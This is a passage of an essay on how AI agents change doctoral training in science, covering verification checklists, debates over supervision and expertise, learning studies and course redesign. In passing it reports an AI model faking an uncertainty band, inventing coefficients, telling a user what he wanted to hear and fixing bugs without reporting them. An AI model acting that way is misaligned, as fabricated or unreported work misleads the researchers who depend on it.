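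2. Find the formula or assumption that everything else depends on. Ask where it came from and whether that source describes the same system. Then derive it yourself, or have another model derive it without seeing the first version.
3. Run the standard tests of the field. Break the formula on purpose first, to make sure that each test can fail.
4. Trace every number in the text and plots back to the program that produced it. The model can do most of this if it goes through the files one at a time.
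5. Read the log for anything missing from the write-up, such as repeated runs, discarded contributions and failed attempts.
6. Compare the result with the hidden data. If they disagree, look for the cause rather than adjusting the formula, and use fresh data for the next comparison.

Most of these steps can be taught with a list, but the second step and naming the tests in the third require knowledge of the subject.

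Knowing when to stop looking for errors is harder. Schwartz's rule was to repeat "Check again" until Claude found nothing new. That is better than asking once, but in December Claude stopped finding errors while the uncertainty band was still fake. A student can roughly estimate how many errors remain by planting some of her own. If she adds ten mistakes to a copy of the draft, and the model finds six of them along with 12 real ones, it is catching about 60 percent. The draft then probably has about 20 real mistakes, eight of them still unfound. This estimate will be too low if the real mistakes are subtler than the planted ones, as a wrong central formula would be.

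### When a long run has stopped making progress

A long run needs a measure of progress that the model can't improve just by writing a better summary. It could be the number of formulas that pass on hidden points, the number of guaranteed digits, or the number of coefficients on which two methods agree. If that number hasn't changed over the last few checks, the run may be stuck, even if the log shows a lot of activity.

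It is a bad sign if the log shows that the model has switched from changing the derivation to changing parameters, keeps rerunning the same thing with small variations, or still fails a test after every repair while its explanations get longer. Telling the model to try harder doesn't help in these cases. Schwartz noticed that when he forced Claude to think deeply about something, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, justified or not. It is usually more productive to try a smaller case with a known answer, or to give the step to a fresh model, as he did with the integral that GPT solved.

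A measure can stay flat even when a run isn't stuck. In Muller's recurrence, the number of guaranteed digits for the hundredth term is zero with 16 working digits and still zero with 50, but about 146 with 300. Someone who stopped at 50 would have given up on a method that works. She could have avoided this by running 10, 20 and 30 steps, seeing that the calculation loses about the same number of digits each time, and estimating how many she would need for a hundred. But more digits would not have helped with the long statistical product, where interval arithmetic failed, giving bounds 10²² wide. So before she extends a run, a student should ask the model what is limiting it, and test the explanation on a version small enough to finish in a few minutes.

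## Learning to judge work one has not done by hand

The hardest of these checks depend on knowing the subject. Schwartz knows his from decades of research, and for most of that time no model could help him. The difficulty for those who come after him looks like this:

1. Checking a model's technical work takes expertise in the subject.
2. Scientists have so far acquired that expertise by doing technical work themselves.
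3. Models now do that work.
4. So unless students can become experts in some other way, fewer and fewer scientists will be able to check what models produce.

Some checks take no expertise. Anyone patient enough could have found the invented coefficients in the C-parameter drafts, and a short program can compare two lists of 100,000 numbers. The argument is about errors that nobody has a ready-made test for, such as a central formula that belongs to a different physical system.

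The history behind the argument is also weaker evidence than it looks. Every expert alive learned by doing technical work, but until recently nobody had a choice, so we can't tell from their careers which part of the work taught them. They also argued with advisers, sat through seminars and watched their own ideas fail. *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?*, from Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, warns that students are losing "one of the ordinary settings in which disciplinary judgment is formed". If they are losing only one of those settings, the others might make up for it.

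A student can still do technical work that a model can do, but because the model is faster, she and her adviser will be tempted to leave it to the model. Most of the argument therefore depends on whether someone who isn't yet an expert can become one by supervising a model.

### Alice and Bob

In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, the astrophysicist Minas Karamanis (2026) thinks a scientist can't learn to judge work she hasn't done by hand. He imagines a new professor with two doctoral students, Alice and Bob. Each gets a well-defined project on galaxy data that would take the professor a month or two and should take a student about a year. Alice reads the papers with a pencil in hand, writes her own code and gets stuck on the coordinate system. Bob has an AI agent summarize the papers, explain the statistics, fix the code and write the article.

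Alice's and Bob's weekly reports look the same, and at the end of the year each has published one sound paper. But Alice can now write a statistical model from scratch, and can see from a plot that the normalization is off before she checks it. Bob can do no more without his agent than he could before his first year.

Karamanis then concludes from Schwartz's December project that "the supervision is the physics". Schwartz caught the faked plots and the suspicious logarithm because he had done similar calculations by hand for years. If Bob had supervised Claude instead, Karamanis writes, the paper would have been wrong and neither of them would have known. He also complains that Schwartz doesn't say how much a beginner needs the grunt work. The complaint is unfair, because Schwartz wrote in the same essay that students learn largely by doing that work.

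The essay also claims that nobody can pick out the instructive parts of a project in advance. A student may find out only three years later, on a different problem, that an afternoon of debugging taught her something fundamental about her data. If that is right, she can't hand the boring half of the work to a model and keep the useful half. Karamanis compares this with students who read the solutions to textbook exercises, feel they understand them, and discover in the exam that they didn't.

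He and most people in his group use agents. He sees no harm in asking a model to discuss an idea, recall a plotting command or format a citation, but he objects to letting it choose the method, interpret the data or write the argument. The colleagues he thinks use agents well all learned to do the work before they began using agents.

Alice and Bob are invented, so their story explains the claim but isn't evidence for it. The story assumes that Bob learns nothing from a year of having statistical methods explained to him. In practice, Bob would probably learn something, and Alice would probably let an agent fix some of her code. Boxo Barks' *The machines are not, in fact, fine* (2026), a hostile review, also disputes the essay's claim that what matters about a scientist can't be counted, because there are ways, though imperfect, to measure how well a student understands science. The story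 suggests one, an exam taken without the agent, which would tell Alice and Bob apart within an hour.

Karamanis expects readers to reply that better models will soon stop making such mistakes. He answers that better models only widen the range of problems they can attempt, and that someone must still know what the answer should look like. In March that was a reasonable reading of Schwartz's experience. By late August, one sentence was enough to start Claude on the nine-loop amplitude, and agreement between two independent routes replaced most of the checking a supervisor would have done. Supervision is therefore no longer most of the physics when a problem has a clear recipe and an exact test. But Epoch's November results suggest that Karamanis is still right when someone has to notice that an experiment is badly designed. A student who starts a doctorate now will finish in about 2031, and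 it's hard to say how much checking people will still have to do by then.

### Trained people as a purpose of research

Karamanis draws part of his case from *Why do we do astrophysics?* (Hogg, 2026). David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, argues that people are always the purpose of research and never merely its means, so a professor should give a graduate student a task only if the student benefits from doing it. This argument would hold even if models never made a mistake. Hogg is uncomfortable when people say a model does something "better than a graduate student", because they are treating students as labour.

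Hogg's case rests partly on an unusual feature of astrophysics, that its results have almost no practical use. Nothing outside the field depends on whether the Universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. He even claims that astrophysicists don't do their work to learn the answers, because anyone who can get a doctorate in the subject could earn enough elsewhere to employ several astrophysicists and get the answers sooner. They stay because they want to do astrophysics. If models did all of it, papers would still appear, but eventually there would be no astrophysicists.

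Hogg's point about money proves less than he wants. People can want both to know something and to be the one who finds it out, and the public that pays for telescopes may well want the answers. Hogg himself says that astronomers have a duty to spend other people's money efficiently, and that if a model can do something important cheaply, it isn't obvious they can ignore it. He also says there may be room for debate in sciences that help people directly. A patient benefits from a new drug whether or not a student learned anything from developing it. Several of the 18 fields in Schwartz's summer, such as genetics and the statistics of clinical trials, are closer to medicine than to cosmology in this respect.

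But trained people are useful as well as ends in themselves. Few of Hogg's doctoral students became research astrophysicists, and most graduates in the field go into technology, finance or engineering. According to Hogg, Germany's Max Planck Society supports astrophysics explicitly because the field trains a technical workforce. So at least some institutions have a reason to care whether they get Alice or Bob, though Karamanis thinks institutions have none.

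Schwartz comes close to Hogg's view when he looks further ahead. He wrote in March that AI may outperform people at everything in about ten years, and that theoretical physics could then become like music theory or French literature, a subject for people who enjoy thinking in a certain way. In that case, nobody would need a student's results, and her learning would be the only reason to do the work.

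Hogg rejects both a complete handover to models and a ban on them, which would require constant policing and restrict academic freedom. He passes on a colleague's rule of thumb that scientists should treat a model like a colleague who isn't a co-author. Such a colleague might help find a paper or speed up some code, but wouldn't write the code or the introduction. Schwartz's December project breaks this rule throughout.

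### Can supervising teach judgment?

Schwartz gives his own experience as a reason for optimism. In March he wrote that he never gets stuck any more and is "constantly learning". He had four or five projects running at a time, including ambitious ones that mostly failed, so he was seeing far more calculations succeed and fail than he used to. There is no reason to doubt him, but he already understands much more that he can connect those calculations to than a second-year student would.

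The better algorithm Claude showed him is more awkward for Karamanis, since weeks of coding by hand hadn't led him to it. But he had already struggled with the worse one, so he was in a good position to see why the new one was better. A student who got the better algorithm straight away would have a faster program but might never learn what was wrong with the obvious approach.

Earlier tools removed routine work too, and few people think calculators ruined physics. Hogg rejects this comparison. He says twelve-year-olds don't need to do long division, except perhaps to learn the concept, but doctoral students very much should be writing code, reading papers and plotting results. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the question is why students should do these things.

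A more useful way to compare the tools is by how much checking they need. Someone using a calculator doesn't need to be able to check its divisions, because it almost never gets one wrong, and she still decides what to divide. A model makes more mistakes and often also decides what to calculate. By this standard, the BootLoops routines that guarantee their digits are a lot like calculators, so students can safely skip that arithmetic, but Claude's choice of formula still needs checking.

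People can also learn to supervise by doing it, as professors presumably do with students. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. About 37 percent of the accounts described work that had been out of reach, and developers reported learning new skills with AI. Choudhuri argues that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to keep supplying the judgment it lacks, and that their own judgment can grow as they do. However, these were professionals describing their own progress, and people often misjudge what they have learned.

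Another problem with learning to check by checking is that supervisors learn only from the errors they find out about. When Alice's code fails, she can't continue until she knows why, but Bob may never learn that his agent fixed a bug without reporting it or that a plausible curve came from a wrong formula. In a year of supervising, a student might see twenty times as many calculations as she could do herself. If she notices only the kinds of mistake she could already recognise, she'll get plenty of practice with those and hardly any with others.

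### A trial with 52 programmers

*How AI impacts skill formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomized trial by Anthropic, comes closest to testing this. The company recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least once a week for over a year but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. After a ten-minute warm-up, they had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, then took a quiz without AI, which everyone knew was coming. During the main task, one group had an AI assistant that would write the correct solution if asked, while the other wrote everything by hand.

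The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person who coded by hand would score above about 77 percent of the AI group. With so few people, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. Anthropic sells AI assistance and had little reason to want this result, which makes the finding more credible.

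The groups differed most on the debugging questions, which were about where code fails and why. Debugging is the part of the quiz most like checking a model's work, so the result bears on whether someone can check programs without having written many. But everyone in the trial could already write Python, so the result doesn't settle the question. Someone who had skipped the course that Schwartz now thinks unnecessary might do much worse, or might need to know different things.

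Anthropic also watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
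| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33 percent. The other twelve averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the people who had no AI. Anthropic didn't assign anyone to a pattern, so this gap may not come entirely from how people used AI. Programmers who ask about concepts may be more curious, or better at programming. The most impressive row also contains only two people. And Anthropic counted a pattern as good if its average score was at least 65 percent, so the scores partly determined which rows count as good.

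Even so, the rows suggest some hypotheses to test. The two people with the highest scores worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything, except that they asked questions afterwards, so people may still learn when a model does the typing. Those who let the assistant find and fix the problems had the lowest scores and were the slowest. Their approach is uncomfortably close to telling a model to check its own draft until it finds nothing new. The seven who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and resolved them alone, yet they took 22 minutes, compared with about 25 for people without AI, so learning didn't obviously slow them down.

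Anthropic suspects that the hand-coders learned to debug by fixing their own mistakes, some of which involved concepts on the quiz. It concludes that even "getting painfully stuck" is probably important for mastery. If that's right, never getting stuck, which is what Schwartz enjoys most about Claude, could also be what harms beginners most.

The trial has two other limits. The quiz came right after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would last a month. The assistant also only answered in a sidebar, whereas an agent such as Claude Code writes, runs and repairs the program, so a user can finish without ever seeing an error message. An agent's effect on learning may well be larger.

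### School mathematics and logic puzzles

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar gap in a much larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, with a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. They all then took an exam without AI.

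During practice, students with the ordinary chat scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the ordinary chat group scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI, and they didn't notice that they had learned less. The tutor's hints prevented this harm, but the tutor group did only about as well on the exam as students without AI. The same model did harm in one form and not in the other, which rules out the claims that AI help always improves learning and that it always harms it.

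A smaller experiment with logic puzzles had a similar result. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that in the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles correctly per minute, while those who hadn't solved 3.86. The participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers probably asked more often, so the help may not have caused the difference. But people consistently scored higher with the AI than they did without it shortly afterwards. A supervisor who judges a student by the AI-assisted results she brings to a weekly meeting will likewise overestimate what she can do alone.

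### Experts and novices using the same agent

If checking takes expertise, experts should get more out of an agent than novices do, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds that they do. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A session counted as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, novices had verified successes in 15 percent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher had them in 28 to 33 percent.

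Expertise mattered more when something went wrong. In sessions that hit trouble, novices reached a verified success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. Novices gave up on 19 percent of those sessions without having written any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. A typical prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice, so experts also had more to check.

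Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and the gain beyond that is modest. If this holds in research, it is good news for students, because a working knowledge of a subject takes much less time to acquire than mastery. A few well-chosen projects might be enough for a student to become a competent supervisor.

But the study's measure of success may hide what experts contribute. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, and a user's explicit approval counted as evidence of success. By that standard, all of Bob's sessions could have counted as verified successes, and so could a session that ended with Schwartz admiring his December plot, before he found out that Claude had faked its uncertainty band. Experts who check more closely find more failures,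 so the true gap between competent and expert users could be wider than the measured one.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, looking for a signature of AI use in their practice records. A stronger signature went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the teams for two international contests. Newer users who reached the university contest tended to do better in settings that prohibit AI if their practice had shifted further towards the signature.

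The study's explanation is that people must have acquired skill themselves to qualify for the contests, which admits those who use AI to add to their practice and screens out those who use it to replace practice. Another possibility is that very good programmers can work well despite habits that would hold others back. The data can't distinguish the two, but under either explanation it is risky for a beginner to copy an expert's way of working. She might see Schwartz running five projects at once and wrongly conclude that she should do the same.

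### What nobody has measured

None of these studies followed doctoral students for years. They measured school mathematics, logic puzzles, short programming tasks or contest results, all of which have known answers. Nobody tested whether a person who trained with agents would later notice that a central formula came from the wrong system, or that a correct result would not interest an ecologist.

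A direct test would randomly assign students to do their first research project with or without an agent, then give both groups the same flawed draft to check some years later. Few departments could do this alone. With ten students in each group, a trial could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 1.3 standard deviations, nearly twice the gap Anthropic found. The models would also have changed several times before the results came in. A month-long version with planted errors would be much easier to run, and advisers would still learn more from it than from further argument about Alice and Bob.

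### Work for a result and work for learning

The experiments do support a distinction between work done to get a result and work done to learn, though the same task can be either. When Schwartz had Claude reproduce one of his own papers, he wanted working code and a test of the new model, so finishing in twenty minutes only helped him. A second-year student can already read the paper's results, so she would reproduce them mainly to learn. If Claude does it for her, she gets a program but misses most of what the exercise was meant to teach her.

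If only the result matters, it makes sense to ask just whether it is right and how much time and money it took. But when a student is meant to learn from the work, speed hardly matters, and the adviser has to find out what the student can do afterwards without the model. The adviser can't judge that from practice scores or finished papers, as the Turkish exam shows.

When deciding which tasks a student should do herself, it helps to ask whether she would need what they teach to notice a mistake that no independent test would reveal. Whoever supervised the C-parameter project had to know what belongs in the central formula, which contributions make up the uncertainty band and which constants should appear in the equations, but nobody needed to know the command for moving a label on a plot. A student could therefore practice by deriving the central formula herself in the simplest case and building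 one uncertainty band from its parts.

Debugging probably belongs on the list too, since that is where the programmers with AI fell furthest behind. A student could spend half an hour looking for the cause of a failure before asking the model, and then ask it to explain the cause rather than just fix the code. For code she hasn't written, she could question the assistant afterwards, as the two programmers did, until she can explain each step without its help. She can leave a model to format citations, translate code between languages, do arithmetic to 300 digits and compute more integrals of a kind she has already done twice by hand.

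Karamanis would object that she can't know in advance which frustrations will teach her something. He may be partly right, since a student who does only the exercises on a list will miss some lessons that nobody thought to include. But the seven programmers who asked only about concepts avoided some of the frustration and scored almost as well as those who went through all of it. She probably doesn't need all of it, though nobody yet knows how much she does need.

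Hogg argues that nobody becomes an astrophysicist by repeating known measurements, because part of the skill is designing a new one and explaining how it fits with what others have done. So some of the work a student does to learn has to be real research on an open question. This makes it harder to separate work done for a result from work done for training, because she will be doing both at once. A model might have finished the same problem in an afternoon, and her adviser will have to accept that the paper comes out later.

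## Changing courses, student projects and research posts

An adviser can accept a late paper from one student, but the department has to decide which courses students take, how examiners test them and how many beginners it can pay for. It will have to decide mostly without evidence, because few of the proposed changes have had even an informal trial.

### The programming course

Schwartz says Python for engineers is the one course he would no longer recommend. Whether a department should drop it depends on what the course was for.

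*What do I teach now?* (2026), a post on a university laboratory's website, describes computing classes that attracted many students from other sciences. The students learned to write code and took that skill back to their laboratories, but the classes didn't teach them to build software successfully. That was taught in pieces across many courses, and the formal teaching had too many prerequisites for anyone but computer science students. The author created a separate course because more reproducible science would need more reproducible software. Science still seems to need such software, since Schwartz's economics project found many discrepancies when it reran published code, though not all were programming mistakes.

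A model can now write the code, so the case for dropping the first kind of course is fairly good. Lerner (2026), in *AI is programming's next abstraction. What should we teach?*, describes AI as the latest in a long series of abstractions that each let programmers ignore some detail. Programmers first rewired the machine for every problem, then wrote binary digits, then assembly language, then languages such as Fortran and C, and then Python, which manages memory for them. Lerner has taught programming for more than 30 years and sells Python courses. He says that in about a year of coding with AI he hasn't defined any data structures, and that he gets more done with fewer bugs.

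If he is right about the series, writing Python may become like writing assembly language, which a few specialists need and most scientists never learn. But a programmer can normally ignore the machine code underneath Python because each command has one defined meaning, whereas an English instruction can have several. Suppose a student has the measurements 4, 5, 5, 6 and 40, and asks a model to remove the outliers and take the average. One common rule removes anything more than two standard deviations from the average. The 40 makes the standard deviation so large that this rule keeps it, and the answer is 12. Another common rule, based on the quartiles, removes the 40 and gives 5. A program using either rule does what she asked, so she needs to read a few lines of code, or try a case she can work out herself, to find out which rule hers uses.

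A department could therefore replace the old course with a shorter one on reading and testing programs. Students would still write some code, partly because the programmers in Anthropic's trial who wrote their own did better at debugging. But students would spend most of their time on programs that run without error messages and give a wrong answer.

Teachers also have to decide when students may start using a model. Heiss, a political scientist who teaches quantitative methods, has cautiously begun to use AI in his own work but tells his students not to, and he wonders whether this is hypocritical. It needn't be, because he has decades of experience with the tools they are still learning. But students need to know when the ban ends. A teacher could let a student use a model for one kind of program, such as a regression, once the student can find mistakes the teacher has planted in a program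 of that kind.

### MIT's committee

In January 2026, MIT's leaders asked a committee of professors, students and staff to assess how people there used AI and to propose a policy. After five months of meetings, the committee concluded that the university had to ask what an MIT education is for. MIT (2026) published the committee's conclusions in August as the *Report of MIT's Ad Hoc Committee on AI Use*.

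The committee wants instructors to decide what students should know and be able to do by the end of a course before deciding where AI would help. It asks whether most students still need to be able to write complex programs by hand, and leaves the answer to instructors and departments. It says everyone should learn some things about AI, including how to specify a problem, how to verify an output, when a model is likely to make things up and when not to use one. These topics would make a reasonable syllabus for the course that replaces Python for engineers. In a survey of MIT students in autumn 2025, more than two thirds of respondents thought AI would be important in their careers, but only 25 percent thought MIT was preparing them adequately to use it.

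According to the committee, AI can already produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate curriculum. Many instructors are responding in the easiest way, by giving timed exams more weight. The committee warns that this would give students less reason to struggle through long problem sets, which is how they master a subject. It prefers oral exams, portfolios of a semester's work, and homework followed by a conversation in class. It also advises against relying on software meant to detect AI writing, because it often misses partial use and sometimes flags students who did nothing wrong.

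Some of its ideas make courses harder rather than safer. In MIT's main software engineering course, projects used to be small and somewhat unrealistic because students had only a semester. With AI coding tools, students can build something close to a commercial product and then study how different designs work in practice.

All this rests on listening sessions, surveys and the members' own experience, not on trials. The committee calls some of its evidence anecdotal, including reports that fewer students meet in study groups. In *AI and education*, MIT's president, Kornbluth (2026), urged everyone at the university to read the recommendations, and in *MIT just called for an educational revolution*, Lerner (2026) expected MIT to back them formally soon. Downes (2026), in *AI and Education*, is less impressed. He thinks the recommendations emphasize campus life because MIT also has to stay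 exclusive as learning becomes easier to get elsewhere. He may be right about the motive, but that is not evidence about whether students learn more from an oral exam. Many universities also could not afford the extra teaching assistants and staffed workspaces.

The recommendations are less specific about research students. The committee contrasts first-year undergraduates, who are still building judgment, with doctoral candidates who use AI to speed up their reading in a field they know deeply. A student starting her first research project belongs to neither group, because she has passed the courses but doesn't know any field deeply. She may already be using an agent every day.

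### Examining students who have a model

Christian Kästner has tried one of the committee's ideas at Carnegie Mellon University, in a course on building software around machine learning that usually has 100 to 170 students. In *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, Kästner (2026) explains that he lets students use AI for everything except exams. He used to ask for written reflections with almost every assignment. Now each student has a 15-minute conversation with a teaching assistant, who asks about the work and follows up on the answers. The conversation counts for 20 percent of the assignment. Quite a few students fail at first, but they can try again without losing points.

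With one assistant for every 20 students, each assistant spends only about five hours per assignment on conversations, plus time for retries. That would be the total for a physics department with 20 new doctoral students.

Kästner is happy with the conversations but not with all the other changes he has had to make. Research on teaching favours frequent small assignments with feedback over a few big exams, but students can easily use AI to avoid doing the small assignments themselves. He used to let students correct and resubmit some work for full credit. Some began handing in whatever a model produced and reading it only after the assistant had found the problems, so he now deducts 10 percent for a resubmission. He keeps other low-stakes exercises, which some students abuse, because they help those who want to learn.

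He doesn't report whether students learn more this way. He has heard that Stanford is running a controlled experiment on similar conversations this autumn, which should provide better evidence than one teacher's satisfaction.

Dan Schwartz, who studies learning at Stanford, would go further and let students use AI in final exams. He argues in an interview with Carron (2026), *With AI, we need to reconsider what it means to learn*, that students will use AI in their careers, so teachers should design exams that are still worth taking with it. He distinguishes testing whether students understand the material from testing how well they can learn what comes next. To test the second, a program could follow a student's attempts at a problem and record whether she keeps repeating a strategy that isn't working or tries a new one.

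He still wants students to know enough to interpret a model's output, and to understand basic ideas such as ratios thoroughly. He thinks teachers could perhaps leave procedures with no fundamental concept behind them to AI. This is sensible but hard to apply. For example, the rule for removing outliers looks like pure procedure, but one large value can inflate the standard deviation so much that the rule misses it.

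A research student needs to pass exams both with and without a model. Before her first project, a department could ask her to derive a standard result at the blackboard, then give her a model, a flawed draft and two hours. Afterwards, it could read the log to see what she did when her first idea failed. Nobody seems to have reported trying this combination with doctoral students.

### The C-parameter problem as a second-year project

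The following plan is an illustration that no department has tried. It turns Schwartz's calculation into a project of about six months, where he would have expected one to two years with a second-year student. He published the answer in January 2026, so an adviser would now have to choose a related problem, such as another measure of the spray's shape with a similar kink. But the original calculation shows how to divide the work.

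For the first two months the student works by hand. She begins with the definition of the C-parameter, which uses three numbers that add up to 1. Each is the share of the particles' momentum that points along one of three perpendicular directions, chosen to fit the spray. The definition is

C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁).

If all the particles fly out along one line, the shares are 1, 0 and 0, so C is 0. If they fly out evenly in all directions, each share is 1/3 and C is 1. Three particles always lie in a plane, so one share is 0 and C is 3λ₁λ₂. This is largest when the other two shares are 1/2 each, so she has found the kink at C = 3/4 in an afternoon, without a computer.

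Next she lets a small share ε of the momentum point out of the plane and divides the rest equally between the other two directions. C becomes 3/4 + 3ε/2 − 9ε²/4, so an ε of 1 percent raises C to about 0.765. An extra particle that stays in the plane can't raise C above 3/4, however much energy it has. A student who had done this short derivation would have had good reason to distrust Claude's draft, in which C rose in proportion to the extra particle's energy.

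The other two tasks she does by hand are harder, and her adviser will have to help with both. She derives the part of the central formula that describes the jets, because Claude copied that part from a different system, and she builds one uncertainty band from its three contributions.

Before the model runs anything, she writes down what she expects and gives the page to her adviser:

- No simulated collision with only three particles will have C above 3/4.
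- The ordinary prediction will break at 3/4, and the resummed curve will pass through smoothly.
- Far from 3/4, the resummed curve will rejoin the ordinary one.
- One of the three contributions will dominate the uncertainty band, and she says which and why.

She may be wrong about the last one, which is partly why she should write it down. A student who sees the finished band first can easily convince herself she would have predicted it.

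The model then compiles and runs the old simulation program, does the long algebra, writes the code for the resummation, makes the plots and searches the literature. She does the checks in the order described earlier and logs what she asked for and what she found. At some point her adviser gives her a draft that may contain a formula from the wrong system, without saying whether it does. She writes the paper's introduction herself, because writing helps even Schwartz think, and a beginner probably needs that help more than he does.

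At the end she defends the work for an hour at a blackboard, without the model. The examiners ask her to derive the 3/4, explain why she couldn't borrow the formula for the jets, and say what is wrong with a band that leaves out the initial collision. They also ask a question she hasn't prepared for, such as what the curve would look like if extra particles could fly out only in the plane. If she understands the first derivation, she can say at once that the curve would end at 3/4.

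MIT's committee wants every thesis to include a statement of how the student used AI. The student's statement could list which steps she derived, which the model did and which she checked by a second method. Schwartz acknowledged that Claude had performed all the calculations and took full responsibility for the paper. He also noted that students are often coauthors on papers they don't fully understand, and that everyone then blames the professor for mistakes. The oral defence would show how much responsibility the student could take for her thesis.

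Schwartz told students to buy a $20 subscription, but *The Vibe Physics Human Moat*, a critical blog post, points out that his project used about 27.5 million input tokens and 8.6 million output tokens. At Anthropic's list prices for that model, $5 and $25 per million, this comes to about $350. A student with a subscription might pay less, because subscriptions often allow more use than the same money buys at list price. MIT gives each person up to $30 of credit a month, so the project would use up almost a year's credit. Some MIT students pay $200 a month or more themselves, and others can't. A department that sets such projects should therefore include the model in its budget, as it would a microscope.

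The plan's main weakness is that the adviser chooses which steps the student does by hand. Karamanis would say that the adviser will leave out some important ones, and the examiners may not notice, because they are likely to ask about the steps the adviser chose.

### Experimental science and automated laboratories

In March, Schwartz advised students who want a scientific career to look into experimental science. Claude can't find out by computation alone what is in a human cell or whether the San Andreas fault is growing, so somebody has to measure it. He also thinks people will keep doing much of the measuring. In physics, this often means reaching into a cramped vacuum chamber to tighten a steel flange by feel, or turning knobs to move a laser beam by a fraction of a millimetre. A robotic hand that could do this safely would be very difficult and expensive to build.

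If models produce more hypotheses, laboratories will need more measurements to test them, and many scientists already report growing backlogs. It is less certain that people will do the testing.

Automated laboratories had made some progress before he wrote this. In July 2025 engineers at North Carolina State University described a system that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a continuous flow of liquid, measures them as they form and chooses the next experiment itself. It collected at least ten times as much data as similar earlier systems. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and cut the cost of producing it by about 40 percent. People still had to handle the reagents and improve some of the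 procedures.

Both systems repeat one kind of operation many times with standard equipment, unlike tightening a flange by feel. Suppose a robot takes 200 hours to set up and saves an hour each time it runs a procedure. Automation makes sense for a laboratory that runs the procedure 5,000 times, but not for one that runs it 20 times. If a model writes the control software and cuts the set-up to 40 hours, automation breaks even after 40 runs instead of 200. So Schwartz's advice is strongest for one-of-a-kind apparatus and for measurements in places that are hard to standardise, such as the forest on Barro Colorado Island. It is much weaker for a student who expects to spend her doctorate moving liquids between plastic plates.

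Some laboratory work needs human hands but not a scientist. Schwartz jokes that AI will be bossing us around in the laboratory. If it does, a job tightening flanges might be secure without being a research career. A student who takes his advice should look for a group where she would design the measurement and decide whether to trust it, as well as operate the equipment.

Schwartz offers less practical advice for theorists. He finds it ironic that, if their subject becomes a pursuit like French literature, the sciences will have spent 30 years displacing the humanities, which may be all that survives. He puts this change about ten years away but gives no evidence for the date, and a department can't plan around it. The comparison also has implications for jobs, which he doesn't discuss. Universities pay for literature departments largely because students want to take their courses, while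 research grants pay for many doctoral students in physics. If theoretical physics came to depend on teaching in the same way, it would probably survive with far fewer research posts. A student who starts now might find a permanent post in theory even harder to get when she finishes than it is today. She can still sensibly choose theory because she loves it, but she should also learn something that people outside physics will pay for.

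### Junior researchers in 41 million papers

The largest study so far of AI and scientific careers appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues examined 41 million papers in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and checked its results against experts' labels.

They counted a scientist as junior until she first appeared as last author, the position many sciences give to the head of a project. Zinner reports that papers that used AI had about two junior authors and other papers nearly three, a difference of 31 percent. Juniors who adopted AI were estimated to reach last authorship about 1.4 years sooner. *The Real Reason Science is Broken*, by a neuroscientist at New York University, adds that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations.

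The results were less encouraging for the field as a whole. The team used another model to map papers by subject, with similar papers close together, and found that papers that used AI covered a nearly 5 percent smaller range of topics than papers that did not. The team also measured how much scientists engage with one another's work by checking whether papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other. These papers cited each other 22 percent less often when the earlier paper used AI.

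The study counts authors per paper, not posts, so it doesn't show that AI has already removed a third of the junior posts. A laboratory that went from ten papers with three juniors each to fifteen papers with two would still have 30 junior authorships. Karpf, a scholar of political communication, quotes another commentator on the study, who points out that all these relationships are associations and don't establish a cause. Scientists who take up AI may have been more ambitious to begin with, or may work in new fields with few senior people to compete with. Last authorship isn't always a sign of leadership either, since papers in Schwartz's field, theoretical particle physics, usually list authors alphabetically.

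Most of the papers were also written before generative AI. According to *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, the study counts many kinds of machine learning as AI. A typical case might be a group that trained a program to classify images of galaxies, which could easily have created work for a student with the right skills. That is different from an agent doing the student's own calculation. The study shows that papers can have fewer juniors while the juniors who use AI do well, but we can't infer from this how many beginners a laboratory will hire now.

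### Why a laboratory might stop taking beginners

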